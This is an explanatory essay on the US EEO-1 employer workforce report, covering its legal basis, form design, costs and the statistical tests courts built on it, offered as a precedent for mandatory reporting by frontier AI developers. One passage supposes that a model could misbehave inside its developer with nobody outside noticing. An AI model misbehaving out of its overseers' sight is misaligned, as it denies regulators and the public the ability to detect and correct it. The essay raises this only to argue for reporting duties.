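# Mandatory employer workforce reports as a precedent for mandatory reporting by frontier AI developers

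## Why a regulator would want routine reports from every large firm

Since 1966, large private employers in the United States have had to file a yearly report, the EEO-1, that counts their workers by job category, race or ethnicity, and sex. They file it with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ban on job discrimination, whether or not anyone has accused them of anything. By 2017, nearly 70,000 employers were filing reports covering more than 50 million workers, according to *Awareness in Practice* (2019), a study of access to demographic data for anti-discrimination work.

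Governments are working out what the companies that build the most capable AI systems should have to tell them. The EEO-1 gives them sixty years of experience with a reporting duty, meaning a legal duty on every firm in a class to file specified data on a fixed schedule. Some of that experience is discouraging, since the EEOC itself proposed in July 2026 to abolish the form. This section explains why an agency would want head counts from thousands of firms that nobody had complained about.

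### Title VII and the early EEOC

Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin in hiring, firing, promotion, pay and working conditions. It also binds unions and employment agencies, but it does not impose quotas. The EEOC's own history, *The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1968), explains that nobody can use Title VII to force an employer into preferential hiring to correct an imbalance in its workforce.

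Congress set up the EEOC to administer all this, with five members, no more than three of them from one party, but gave it no power to force employers to comply. The House bill would have let the commission take employers to court, but the Senate removed that provision. The process began when a worker filed a sworn charge. If the worker's state had its own fair-employment agency, the EEOC first had to give that agency 60 days to act, or 120 if the agency was new. Then an EEOC investigator gathered facts, the commissioners voted on whether there was reasonable cause to proceed, and a separate conciliator tried to persuade the employer to reach an agreement. If the employer refused, the EEOC could do nothing more. The worker could sue, and so could the Attorney General where he saw a "pattern or practice" of discrimination, but he had filed only ten such cases by the end of 1967. The legal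 scholar Michael Sovern called the commission "a poor, enfeebled thing". Congress did not let the EEOC itself sue private employers until 1972.

Much of what is known about how this worked in practice comes from Richard Nathan of the Brookings Institution, who studied the agency for the US Commission on Civil Rights. *Jobs & Civil Rights* (Nathan, 1969) draws on some 250 interviews in Washington and in cities from Memphis to San Francisco, and describes an agency hampered by an early choice about its mission.

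### What complaints miss

In 1965, people disagreed about whether the EEOC should mainly promote fair hiring through education or handle charges from aggrieved workers. The agency chose to focus on charges and was overwhelmed by them. It had expected about 2,000 in its first year but received 8,852, by its own count. By 1968, an average charge took 16 months to process.

Conciliation helped few people. Nathan reports that it brought direct relief to 826 people nationwide between July 1965 and February 1968. The commission estimated that more than 20,000 others had gained indirectly, through jobs or promotions that followed from an agreement. Nathan considered that figure "at best a rough guess" and judged that, even if it were right, the effect was very small relative to the national labor force.

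More money and staff could have shortened the queue of complaints, but would have done less to change who filed them. A charge had to be in writing and under oath, and Nathan's interviewees repeatedly said that fear of retaliation kept people from filing. One Black civil rights leader in the South guessed that fewer than a tenth of the Black residents of his community who had grievances would swear to a complaint. This is only one man's guess, but nothing else in the study contradicts it. Many workers did not know the procedure existed. Roughly half of the race cases came through two organizations, the NAACP and the separate NAACP Legal Defense Fund, so where complaints came from depended partly on where those organizations were active.

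Even someone with the courage and legal advice to complain usually cannot tell why a firm turned them down. In an invented example, a firm has 100 jobs and 1,000 equally qualified applicants, 200 of them Black and 800 white. It hires 5 Black applicants and 95 white ones, which are success rates of 2.5 percent and about 12 percent. The other 195 Black applicants and 705 white applicants all receive the same rejection letter. At equal rates the firm would have hired 20 Black applicants, so discrimination kept about 15 of them from being hired, but nobody can tell which 15, not even the applicants themselves. Any rejected Black applicant who complained would probably be unable to show that the firm would otherwise have hired them, even though its hiring totals make the discrimination obvious.

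The EEO-1 supplies totals, though not quite the ones in this example, because the form covers a firm's employees and not its applicants. Even so, it could reveal things that no charge would. In the 1966 reports, 1,827 of 4,249 establishments (single workplaces, such as an office or a shop) in New York City had no Black white-collar employees. A zero does not prove that a particular office discriminated, especially a small one, but the citywide pattern was hard to explain away, and finding it did not depend on anyone coming forward.

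Nathan wrote that the EEOC could use such figures to pick out employers whose minority share was unusually low for the local population. It could then investigate them on a "Commissioner charge", a complaint that a member of the commission files without waiting for a worker to do so. He saw an obstacle in the clause of Title VII against preferential treatment to cure an imbalance. He therefore suggested that the commission use the EEO-1 figures only to decide which employers should get a questionnaire about their personnel practices, and then use the figures and the answers together to decide whether to file a charge. Any charge would then go through the ordinary steps. Using filed data to choose whom to investigate is called screening, and the data don't have to be nearly as conclusive for this as they would to prove a violation.

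He did not want to drop individual complaints, but he objected to an agency that did almost nothing else. Complaints were worth keeping because they come with a named person, a date and an account of what a supervisor said, none of which is in a table of head counts. Early cases also let commissioners and judges work out what "discrimination" meant in law. In the argument over abolishing the form, Fortune (2026) similarly observed that individual claims can go ahead without workforce statistics, while cases about a whole firm's layoffs or pay become much harder to build.

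### What AI developers know and outsiders do not

An AI model, as the term is used here, is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of internal numbers until the program handles its training data well. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It only indirectly measures what the model can do, but lawmakers like it because it lets them set a clear threshold. An executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, set the threshold for reporting at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences (*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, 2024).

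Deployment data are figures on who uses a model, where and how much. They include internal deployment, which is the developer's own use of a model, often before the public has access to it. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, for instance by helping an intruder break into a hospital's network. Laws that require developers to report such events usually call them "critical safety incidents", and each law defines that term in its own way.

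Developers know far more about all of these than anyone else does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, concluded that the laboratories hold the fullest information about what their models can do and what risks they carry. It cited a 2024 index that scored the major developers on openness. The average score was 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for measures against risk and 15 percent for the effects of models once in use, which a regulator would have the most trouble finding out about alone.

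Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on a Bloomberg podcast in June 2026 that AI would by default be understood by the companies building it but not broadly by others, and that disclosure should eventually be a legal requirement. In the same conversation, which The Transcript Desk published as *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, he said that Anthropic's engineers were writing about eight times as much code in 2026 as they had from 2021 through 2024, with AI agents doing much of the work. Outsiders have this figure about internal deployment because Anthropic decided to release it, and the company chose what to measure and when to publish. Another developer could choose a different measure or release nothing, and outsiders would then be unable to compare the two companies.

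An AI user is in a somewhat similar position to the rejected applicant, because someone who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot has seen only one conversation. Finding out whether the model does the same for one user in ten or one in ten million requires data from across its conversations, which the developer holds. Testing before release will not settle the question either. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that many risks of frontier models depend on context and may appear only after deployment, and that regulators should therefore collect structured incident data from developers and users, as they long have in healthcare and transportation.

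Outsiders can examine a released model more easily than they could a 1960s personnel office, because they can put the same question to the model a thousand times and publish the results, whereas no rejected applicant could run the hiring process again. But a developer's internal use of its models is even more hidden from outsiders than the personnel office was. If a model misbehaves inside the company that built it, there may be no customer to notice and no injured party to complain, so a regulator that waited for complaints would be relying on the developer's own staff to report the problem.

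Bommasani and colleagues add a historical reason for not leaving disclosure to the firms. Researchers at ExxonMobil modeled the course of global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. The example shows that a firm may know a great deal and not disclose it, but it is a weaker argument for a standard form. A yearly return with boxes for barrels and emissions would not have revealed the climate models, because a form collects only what its designers thought to ask for.

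### Four ways to get information out of a firm

Debates about AI "transparency" often conflate several duties that differ in who must provide information, what triggers the duty, and who can read the information provided.

Routine reporting works like the EEO-1. Every firm in the class answers the same questions on the same schedule, whether or not it is suspected of wrongdoing, and sends the answers to a government agency. The answers need not be public. At a hearing in August 2026, the EEOC's legal counsel pointed out that members of the public cannot look up a company's EEO-1 report at the agency, and that an agency employee who leaks one risks a fine or prison (transcript of the EEOC's *Meeting of August 11, 2026*, 2026). Incident reporting also belongs in this category, except that each report is due after an event rather than on a set date. A firm that misses a yearly report has clearly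 broken the rule, but a developer that files no incident reports for a year may have a safe model or may not have looked for incidents.

California's training-data transparency law, one of the measures that *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines, requires developers of generative AI to post a description of the data they trained on. Researchers, journalists and customers can use these public disclosures, but so can competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers, which gives a company a reason to write as little as the law allows.

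A regulator sends an investigative demand to one firm, for a particular reason, and can use it to get much more detail than a routine report provides. In a recent case, the EEOC went to court to enforce a subpoena against a California supermarket chain that it was investigating for failing to hire non-Hispanic people. The investigation rested on a commissioner's charge, and the agency's court filing mentioned the chain's EEO-1 reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Plan to Cut Race, Sex Reports Carries Downsides for Agency*. The EEOC already had the few rows of numbers in those routine reports and sought to supplement them through the subpoena with information it did not have.

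In an on-site inspection, officials read records where the firm keeps them, question staff and check whether the filed figures are true. For an AI developer, it might mean giving outside testers direct access to an unreleased model. Inspection is the most thorough of these methods and the most expensive, and it addresses a weakness of routine reports, which is that firms write their own. Bommasani and colleagues likewise distinguish public disclosure, third-party assessment and adverse event reporting, and they want independent checks on what companies claim.

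### The question for AI

A routine filing duty might let a regulator find systematic problems in AI, as the EEO-1 was meant to do in employment. Under the proposal here, developers would report on their own models. A bill that Senators Warner and Hawley introduced in November 2025 would instead have employers report to the Labor Department every quarter how many layoffs, hires and retrainings were due to AI, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?* Those filings would measure AI's effect on jobs but not whether a model is safe.

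The EEOC had about 400 staff in 1968 and had received some 40,000 EEO-1 reports for 1966 alone. It could not visit every employer, so it needed a way to decide where to look that used little staff time, and it had enough reports to compare each employer with similar ones. There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could keep a team at each one and would hardly need reports to decide where to send people. It might still need them to learn what is happening inside the firms, but the EEO-1 was not designed for that purpose.

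## What employers had to file and under what authority

One subsection of Title VII authorized the EEOC to collect those tens of thousands of reports. The agency could require every large employer to count its workers and submit the result, though it could not order an employer to hire or promote anyone.

### Section 709(c)

Section 709(c), as it now appears in the U.S. Code, requires employers, unions and employment agencies to make records relevant to whether anyone has broken the law against job discrimination, and to keep them for as long as the commission prescribes. They must also draw up reports from those records. The commission can prescribe these reports "after public hearing" where they are "reasonable, necessary, or appropriate" for enforcement. An employer that would suffer undue hardship can ask the commission for an exemption and, if the commission refuses, go to a federal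 court.

The subsection does not mention race, sex, job categories or a yearly form. Congress left all of that to the commission, and arguably left it free to require no reports at all. The EEOC (2026) took that view in its proposal to end the reports, which the commissioners approved two to one (Greene, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, 2026). According to the proposal, Congress obliged the agency to demand records only for apprenticeship and other training programs. David Fortney, who spoke for an association of large employers at the EEOC hearing in August 2026, argued that the statute is mandatory because it repeatedly uses the word "shall". His reading looks weaker, because the subsection requires employers to file whatever the commission prescribes but sets no minimum for what the commission must prescribe.

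The EEOC's *Administrative History* (1968) traces the public hearing requirement to an amendment by the bill's opponents in the House. The Senate then exempted employers that already kept records under a state or local fair-employment law from keeping a second set for the EEOC, although the agency could ask for extra notations on the existing records.

This made it doubtful whether the EEOC could demand reports in any state with its own law, including New York and California. According to later chapters of the history, beginning with the EEOC's *Technical Assistance*, the commission got around the problem in March 1966 by deciding to give state and local agencies free EEO-1 data if they agreed not to survey the same employers again. Kentucky's agency was the first to sign a full agreement, and more than two dozen state agencies had signed by late 1968. In 1972 Congress dropped the exemption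 and told the EEOC instead to consult other agencies and share its data with state and local ones on request.

### The rule of February 1966

The EEOC took the demographic categories for its form from Standard Form 40, which the President's Committee on Equal Employment Opportunity had used to collect demographic data. President Kennedy had set up the committee in 1961 to police companies with federal contracts. President Johnson abolished it in 1965, and its work passed to the Labor Department, which created the Office of Federal Contract Compliance to do it. The EEOC published a proposed rule in November 1965 and adopted the final rule twelve weeks later, on February 17, 1966.

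The EEOC and the contract office used the new form jointly, so a contractor could satisfy both agencies with one filing. They ran it through a Joint Reporting Committee with Plans for Progress, a group of large corporations that had volunteered to widen their hiring. The arrangement also gave the EEOC a form that many of the largest companies had some practice filling out.

As of July 2026, the *Employer Information Report* subpart of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires every employer that is subject to Title VII and has 100 or more employees to file the EEO-1, officially called Standard Form 100. Employers must follow the directions on the form and in its instructions, and must keep a copy of their latest report for each unit. The rule does not list job categories or racial groups, so the EEOC has been able to change the form without rewriting the rule.

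But the EEOC has needed White House approval to change the form. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to collect information from ten or more people must publish its plan, take public comments and get clearance from the Office of Management and Budget (National Partnership for Women & Families, *EEO-1 Data Collection*, 2026). Clearance lasts three years at most. The clearance requirement can be an obstacle. In 1981, the budget office rejected a revision of the EEO-2, a related form for apprenticeship programs, and the EEOC stopped collecting it.

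When the commission adopted the 100-employee filing threshold, it matched the coverage of Title VII, which in its first year applied only to employers of at least that size. The act's coverage then widened in steps to employers with 25 workers, but the filing threshold did not change, so smaller employers were bound by the ban on discrimination without having to report. Federal contractors had to file if they had at least 50 employees and a contract worth at least $50,000, and banks of that size had to file if they held government funds of any amount. The 50-employee threshold was based on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the Labor Department has since proposed to remove the contractor regulations.

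### The first form

On the 1966 form, employers reported the number of men and women in each of nine occupational categories. They also reported the number of men and women in each category who belonged to one of four minority groups, which the form labeled "Negro," "Oriental," "American Indian" and "Spanish American." They did not report white workers separately. Subtracting the minority workers from the total did not give an exact count of white employees, because the four groups excluded people from Southeast Asia and the Indian subcontinent.

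Employers identified workers' race by sight. The instructions discouraged them from asking, and allowed them to place a worker in the group he or she appeared to belong to or was regarded in the community as belonging to. Herbert Hammerman, then the EEOC's chief of reports, said that the agency relied on sight to appease the NAACP. Two employers might well have classified the same person differently. But a supervisor who discriminates also goes by appearance, so identifying race by sight made more sense here than it would in a census.

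The definitions shifted for decades. By the late 1970s employers had to report the race of all workers, not only minority workers. The EEOC redefined the Hispanic category at least twice in the 1970s. In 1978 it narrowed "American Indian" to people who maintained a cultural identification through a tribe or community, and moved people of Southeast Asian origin into "Asian or Pacific Islander." The EEOC cites these changes in its 2026 proposal as evidence that the categories are arbitrary. The changes distort a comparison of one firm in 1970 with itself in 1980 more than a comparison of two firms in the same year, because those two firms use the same definitions.

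### The present form

The commission adopted the current layout in 2005 and put it into effect in 2007. The changes split the old category of officials and managers in two, added a group for people of two or more races, and made employees' own statements the preferred source for race. If an employee declines to answer, the employer can identify the employee's race from observation or personnel records.

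Employers now sort employees into ten job categories. Senior executives and other managers have one each, and the remaining eight are for professionals, technicians, sales staff, administrative support, service workers, skilled craft workers, operatives (such as machine operators and drivers), and laborers and helpers. Within each category, they first separate out employees who are Hispanic or Latino, then sort the rest as white, Black, Asian, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, or two or more races. Each of these seven groups has separate columns for men and women, which gives 140 cells in all. Employers could mention nonbinary employees in a comment until the EEOC removed that option in 2025.

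The figures come from a single pay period that the employer picks from the last three months of the year, and they include part-time and remote workers. An employer with one workplace files one report. An employer with more than one files a report for its headquarters, a report for each other workplace and a consolidated report for the whole company, so a retailer with a headquarters and 30 shops files 32 reports.

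The table below shows how a warehouse with 120 workers might fill in its report. The numbers are invented, and the table leaves out the empty rows and columns.

| Job category | Hispanic men | Hispanic women | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Asian men | Asian women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First or mid-level managers | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
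| Administrative support | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Operatives | 7 | 1 | 18 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Laborers and helpers | 15 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Total | 22 | 9 | 35 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 120 |

White employees make up 41 percent of this workforce and hold seven of the eight management jobs, while Hispanic employees make up 26 percent and hold none. An official could spot this in seconds and make the same comparison for every warehouse in the region.

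### What the form leaves out

The same official could not tell from the form why the warehouse has no Hispanic managers. Perhaps the company passed over several good candidates, perhaps nobody applied, or perhaps all eight managers have been in their jobs for twenty years. Employers do not report applicants, hires, promotions or dismissals on the EEO-1, and they reported pay only for 2017 and 2018. At the August 2026 hearing, the EEOC's legal counsel listed many other omissions, including benefits, training, performance, harassment, age and disability. The form also omits religion and national origin, although Title VII forbids discrimination on both grounds.

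The form counts employees at a single point in time, so it also misses people who are hired and leave between counts. If a company hires 20 Black workers in January and dismisses them all in August, none of them will appear in that year's report or the next.

The job categories are also broad. Surgeons and nurses both count as professionals, so a hospital where nearly all the surgeons are men and nearly all the nurses are women might report a fairly even split. The racial categories are similarly broad, and the EEOC notes that they allow a comparison of Asian with white employees but not of Koreans with Indians.

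In the 1966 rule, the commission reserved the right to require special reports from particular employers or groups of employers, provided it followed the procedure in section 709(c). The yearly form was meant to collect limited information, with the option of asking for more detail where the counts looked odd.

### Penalties for false reports and for not filing

Anyone who willfully makes a false statement on the form commits a federal crime punishable by a fine or prison. Title VII protects an employer that left something out in good faith because it was following the commission's written instructions.

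The penalty for not filing at all is much milder. The EEOC can ask a federal district court to order the employer to file, but the rule does not provide for a fine. The rule has included this remedy since 1966, when the agency could not yet sue over discrimination, and Congress added it to section 709(c) in 1972.

The EEOC's *Supporting Statement A*, which the agency sent to the budget office in 2020 to justify the form, reports that 80,396 of the 87,021 eligible employers filed for 2018, a response rate of 92 percent. More than 6,000 companies did not file. Their missing reports hardly affect national statistics but matter more for enforcement, since an employer with something to hide has more reason than others not to file.

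Employers file through the agency's website, which compares new entries with their earlier reports and flags differences that may be errors. This will catch a misplaced digit, but not an employer that enters the same false figures every year.

### Scale and cost

The EEOC published the usual figures for the size of the collection in a May 2023 notice and reused them in its 2026 proposal. It expected about 110,000 employers to file, with the following workload (reports and hours are rounded to the nearest thousand).

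| Type of report | Minutes for each | Reports a year | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer with one establishment | 45 | 44,000 | 33,000 |
| Consolidated, for the whole company | 0 | 66,000 | 0 |
| Headquarters | 50 | 66,000 | 55,000 |
| Each other establishment | 150 | 2,060,000 | 5,150,000 |
| All reports | | 2,236,000 | 5,238,000 |

The EEOC estimated the cost to employers at $273 million a year and its own cost at $3.9 million, most of it for contractors. The agency spends about $35 for each employer it expects to file. It probably expects too many, because the totals on its website cover 73,000 employers and 56 million employees, according to the National Partnership for Women & Families.

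The $273 million figure is somewhat doubtful. The EEOC gives an hourly wage of $34.87 for the people who prepare the reports, and 5.24 million hours at that wage come to only $183 million. The EEOC does not explain the difference.

The estimated hours are also questionable, because about 98 percent of them come from assuming that each establishment takes two and a half hours to report on. A chain with its personnel records in one database can report on a thousand shops by uploading a file. According to the EEOC's 2020 statement, only about 5 percent of employers uploaded files, but those files held nearly half of all the data on individual establishments.

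The EEOC's cost estimates have varied widely with its assumptions about how companies do the work. In 2016 it assumed that companies did most of the work centrally, and estimated that the head counts and the planned pay data would together cost $54 million. In 2020 it counted the work report by report and estimated $297 million for the head counts alone. The true cost could plausibly be anywhere from tens of millions of dollars to a few hundred million, and it falls mostly on companies with many sites. The EEOC estimates that an employer with a single workplace spends 45 minutes a year, or about $26.

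The government could not have avoided this expense by using figures it already had. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey employers, but they pledge to use the data only for statistics, so they cannot pass a company's answers to an agency that might investigate the company. The EEOC considered collecting the form only every two years but decided against it because mergers and staff turnover would make the data out of date. Every year, about a quarter of filers asked the agency to change the name of their contact person.

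### Why the filings were comparable

The form was useful in large part because its categories were fixed. Companies have their own job titles, and one firm's "associate" may be another's "analyst" or "assistant manager." The EEOC made each employer translate its titles into the same short list, which lost detail but allowed an official to compare two warehouses. The employer could not leave out an unflattering category or replace it with a better-looking one, as it could in a report it wrote for the public.

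The common reporting period also helped make the reports comparable, though less perfectly. The rule still gives September 30 as the filing deadline, but the EEOC has announced a new window each time, and the deadlines for the last three collections were in December, June and June. The reports remained comparable because the figures still described the last quarter of the year. However, employers could choose which pay period in that quarter to report, so a toy shop could count its Christmas staff by choosing mid-December or leave them out by choosing early October.

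Reports for each establishment mattered because employers usually hire locally. A national total could hide that one plant had no Black employees if another had many. The EEOC therefore had to define an establishment, and it chose a single place where a company does business or carries out services or industrial operations. A regulator of AI developers would similarly have to decide whether a model and its later updates count as one system or several before it could compare anything.

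Employers already had most of the information the form required. A company has to know whom it pays, where they work and what they do, and it keeps those records accurate because wages depend on them. The main exception was race, which payroll offices had no need to record. Employers had to collect it for the government, at first by looking at people, and the EEOC has had to redefine it more often than any other part of the form. AI regulators should expect similar trouble when they ask developers for figures that the companies don't already keep for their own use.

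## How head counts became statistical evidence of discrimination

The invented warehouse in the previous section had eight managers, none of them Hispanic, in a workforce that was 26 percent Hispanic. With so few managers, that could happen by chance. If 26 percent of the candidates for each job had been Hispanic and the company had ignored ethnicity, it would still have ended up with no Hispanic managers about one time in eleven. An official who investigated every warehouse with a report like this would often be investigating a chance result. Courts and agencies needed a way to tell when a count was too low to attribute to chance, and one already existed in elementary statistics.

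### The binomial test

Suppose a firm has n workers in some type of job, and a group makes up a share p of the people it could have hired. If the firm hires without regard to group, each hire is like a draw from a large bag in which a share p of the balls are red. The expected number of workers from the group is np. The actual number will usually be a little higher or lower, and the standard deviation measures how much it tends to vary:

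standard deviation = √(np(1 − p))

About 95 percent of fair firms will fall within two standard deviations of the expected number. About 2.3 percent will fall more than two below it, and about one in 740 will fall more than three below.

If a manufacturer reports 400 craft workers in an area where 20 percent of craft workers are Black, the expected number of Black craft workers is 400 × 0.2 = 80, and the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 8. If it reports only 52, it is 28 short, or 3.5 standard deviations. A firm that hired fairly from this workforce would fall that far short less than once in 4,000 times, so luck is a poor explanation. Discrimination is one of several other possible explanations, and the calculation does not help to choose among them.

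### The Supreme Court adopts the test

Judges had often compared percentages by eye. *Employment Discrimination*, a law review article from the early 1990s, gives the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court relied on an intuitive comparison of raw figures.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the binomial calculation in a footnote to *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). Rodrigo Partida, convicted of burglary in Texas, argued that Hidalgo County had kept Mexican Americans off the grand juries that decided whom to charge. Mexican Americans made up 79.1 percent of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned for grand jury service over 11 years. The expected number under random selection was 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the actual count was about 29 standard deviations too low. The Court put the odds of this happening by chance at less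 than 1 in 10^140. It added that, with samples this large, a gap of more than "two or three" standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the drawing was random.

Partida won by five votes to four, and two of the dissents raised objections that the method still faces. Chief Justice Burger said that the Court should have compared the jurors with the people eligible to serve, who had to be adults and literate in English. The majority answered that even if it used 65 percent, the Mexican American share of residents over 25 with some schooling, the odds of so large a gap arising by chance were still below 1 in 10^50. Justice Powell accepted that chance had not produced the gap but denied that this proved anyone had meant to discriminate. Three of the five commissioners who chose the jurors in Partida's case were themselves Mexican American. A better benchmark, the figure with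 which a count is compared, could address Burger's objection but not Powell's, because it cannot show intent.

Later that year, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to an employer. The government had accused a school district in suburban St. Louis of refusing to hire Black teachers. The trial judge saw nothing suspicious in the low number of Black teachers because the district had few Black pupils. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison and said the district's teachers should be compared with the qualified teachers in the area from which it could recruit.

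The two sides disagreed about whether that area included the city of St. Louis. Black teachers made up 15.4 percent of teachers in the city and the surrounding county together, but 5.7 percent in the county alone. The district wanted to leave the city out because the city's schools had a policy of trying to keep their teaching staff half Black, which might have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs. The table below applies the same formula to the district's figures, using each percentage as the benchmark.

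| Teachers counted | Benchmark | Expected Black teachers | Actual | Standard deviations below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,231 on the staff, 1973–74 | 15.4% | 190 | 22 | 13.2 |
| All 1,231 on the staff, 1973–74 | 5.7% | 70 | 22 | 5.9 |
| 405 new hires, 1972–74 | 15.4% | 62 | 15 | 6.5 |
| 405 new hires, 1972–74 | 5.7% | 23 | 15 | 1.7 |

Black teachers were underrepresented on Hazelwood's staff under either benchmark, but the staff figures could not by themselves show a violation of Title VII. The law had covered public employers only since March 1972, and many of the teachers had been hired before then. A district that had refused to hire Black teachers until 1972 and hired fairly afterward would still have had a mostly white staff in 1974 without having broken Title VII. The Court therefore wanted the trial judge to look at new hires, for which the result depended on the benchmark. It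 sent the case back without choosing a benchmark and asked for evidence on matters such as how many of the city's Black teachers would have preferred to work in a district like Hazelwood.

Justice Stevens thought this was a waste of time. A third of the district's recent hires had lived in the city, so the city was obviously part of its labor market. He guessed that a fair process would have produced 30 or 40 Black hires. Even on the district's own figures, it had hired eight fewer than expected, and one of his law clerks calculated that there was only about a 5 percent chance of a gap that large. Stevens has the stronger argument, since a gap of 1.7 standard deviations is still weak evidence of discrimination and doesn't suggest that the district hired fairly.

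*Hazelwood* helped the government in one respect, because the Court confirmed that a gross disparity can sometimes be enough by itself to make a prima facie case, which the employer must answer or lose. The government also had evidence that principals hired largely on personal impressions and that the district had turned away particular Black applicants.

### Choosing a benchmark

The simplest benchmark is the general population. The Court had accepted it in a case about truck drivers, because many people can drive a truck or learn to. In *Hazelwood*, the Court warned that comparisons with the general population may mean little for jobs that require special qualifications. For those jobs the benchmark should be the qualified workforce, which an official can estimate from census figures on who already does the work locally. But those figures may reflect past discrimination. If local firms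 have long refused to train Black workers as electricians, there will be few Black electricians to hire.

The Court said that data on a firm's actual applicants would also be very relevant. They would show whom the firm turned down, though people may not apply to a firm known for rejecting them. The EEO-1 does not include applicants.

Workforce reports do allow a third kind of benchmark, the average of other firms in the same industry and area. These firms need similar workers, recruit from roughly the same places and fill out the same form. The economist Marc Bendick told the EEOC at its August 2026 hearing that investigators need consistently formatted data from a whole industry to compare an accused employer with others.

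A firm can look normal by this benchmark even if its whole industry employs too few people from a particular group. *Written Testimony of Marc Bendick, Jr., Ph.D* (2011) reported that advertising employed only 55 percent of the expected number of Black professionals and managers. An agency that matched the advertising average would pass a comparison with its peers while employing little more than half the number expected from the wider labor market.

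### Segregation within a firm

The EEO-1 also allows a comparison that needs no outside benchmark, because it shows how a firm spreads different groups across its jobs. Researchers commonly measure this with the index of dissimilarity:

D = ½ Σ |aᵢ/A − bᵢ/B|

Here aᵢ is the number of workers from one group in job category i, A is that group's total, and bᵢ and B are the same figures for the other group. The index is 0 if both groups have the same mix of jobs and 1 if they share no job category. It equals the share of either group that would have to change categories to match the other group's mix.

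In the invented warehouse, 21 of the 31 Hispanic workers (68 percent) were laborers, compared with 15 of the 49 white workers (31 percent). Each of the other three job categories had a smaller percentage of the Hispanic workers than of the white workers. Adding up the four differences and halving the total gives an index of 0.37, so about 37 percent of the Hispanic workers would have to change job categories to match the white workers' mix.

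The index can mislead when a group is small. If the warehouse had only one Hispanic employee, a laborer, the index would be 0.69 however fairly the company had treated him. The index is also low at firms that keep a group out almost completely but spread the few members they hire evenly across jobs. It is more useful for tracking segregation across thousands of workplaces. Sociologists have used it this way to show that segregation fell after 1964 and then stopped falling.

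The Supreme Court refused to treat this sort of internal comparison as sufficient evidence in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). The case concerned Alaskan salmon canneries where Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs and white workers most of the skilled ones. The Court held, five to four, that the workers who sued had to compare the people in the skilled jobs with the qualified people available to fill them, and had to identify the particular hiring practices that had caused the imbalance.

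*Wards Cove* made it harder to win claims of disparate impact, a doctrine that came from *Griggs*. Under it, an employer can break Title VII without meaning to, for example by using a test that one group fails more often and that the job does not require. Congress restored much of the earlier law in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which the legal scholar Selmi credits with overturning or repudiating eight Supreme Court decisions. But workers still generally have to identify a specific practice, as the America First Policy Institute's *Equal Treatment & College Degree Barriers* explains, and the act did not revive the internal comparison that the Court had rejected.

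The disparate impact doctrine is in doubt again. A June 2026 Justice Department opinion concluded that it is unconstitutional in its current form, and Morenoff (2026) argues in *Title VII's Classification Bar* that Congress never put it into Title VII. Even if the doctrine disappears, head counts could still be used in court, because the Supreme Court treated them as evidence of intentional discrimination in *Castaneda* and *Hazelwood*.

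### Other explanations for a gap

The manufacturer in the earlier example might have a good explanation for being 28 workers short. Perhaps most of its craft workers are licensed electricians, and only 13 percent of licensed electricians in the area are Black. The expected number is then 400 × 0.13 = 52, which is the number the firm reported. The EEO-1 has one category for all craft workers, so an official could not see this from the form.

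The test also assumes that each hire is independent of the others, but people often get jobs through friends and relatives. Suppose the manufacturer hired its 400 workers as 200 pairs of friends, each pair of the same race. Chance would then produce larger swings, raising the standard deviation from 8 to about 11.3 and shrinking the gap from 3.5 standard deviations to 2.5. This explanation might not clear the firm, because hiring through friends can itself exclude people. Michael Eastman, who represents an association of employers, told the August hearing about a company that discovered from its own workforce data that an employee referral program was producing a narrow pool of applicants at one of its plants, though nobody had designed the program to exclude anyone.

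The gap may also come from past hiring. If the manufacturer replaces 5 percent of its craft workers each year and starts hiring fairly tomorrow, it will take about 11 years to come within two standard deviations of the benchmark. Until then, an official using the test will keep flagging it, although its current managers may have done nothing wrong. The same delay can protect a firm that has just begun to discriminate, because its earlier hires will keep its numbers up for years.

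The result also depends on the employer's size. With a 20 percent benchmark, a shop with 15 craft workers would be expected to have three Black craft workers. If it had none, it would be only 1.9 standard deviations short, so an official using a threshold of two could never flag it. An employer with 40,000 workers and the same benchmark would cross the threshold if 19.6 percent of them were Black, a difference hardly anyone would care about. The number of standard deviations measures how hard it is to attribute a shortfall to chance, so an official also needs to look at how many jobs are missing.

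### Testing every filer at once

*Hazelwood* involved one employer that the government already had reason to suspect. An agency that applies the test to every EEO-1 report will flag many employers by chance alone. If all roughly 110,000 expected filers hired fairly and the agency ran one test on each, about 2,500 would fall more than two standard deviations below their benchmarks. Raising the threshold to three would cut this to about 150, but the agency would miss more firms that do discriminate.

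In practice an agency would run several tests on each employer, covering different job categories and groups. With ten independent tests, a fair employer has about a one in five chance of failing at least one. Workplaces also differ for innocent reasons, such as their neighborhoods or the skills they need, so even more fair employers would probably be flagged.

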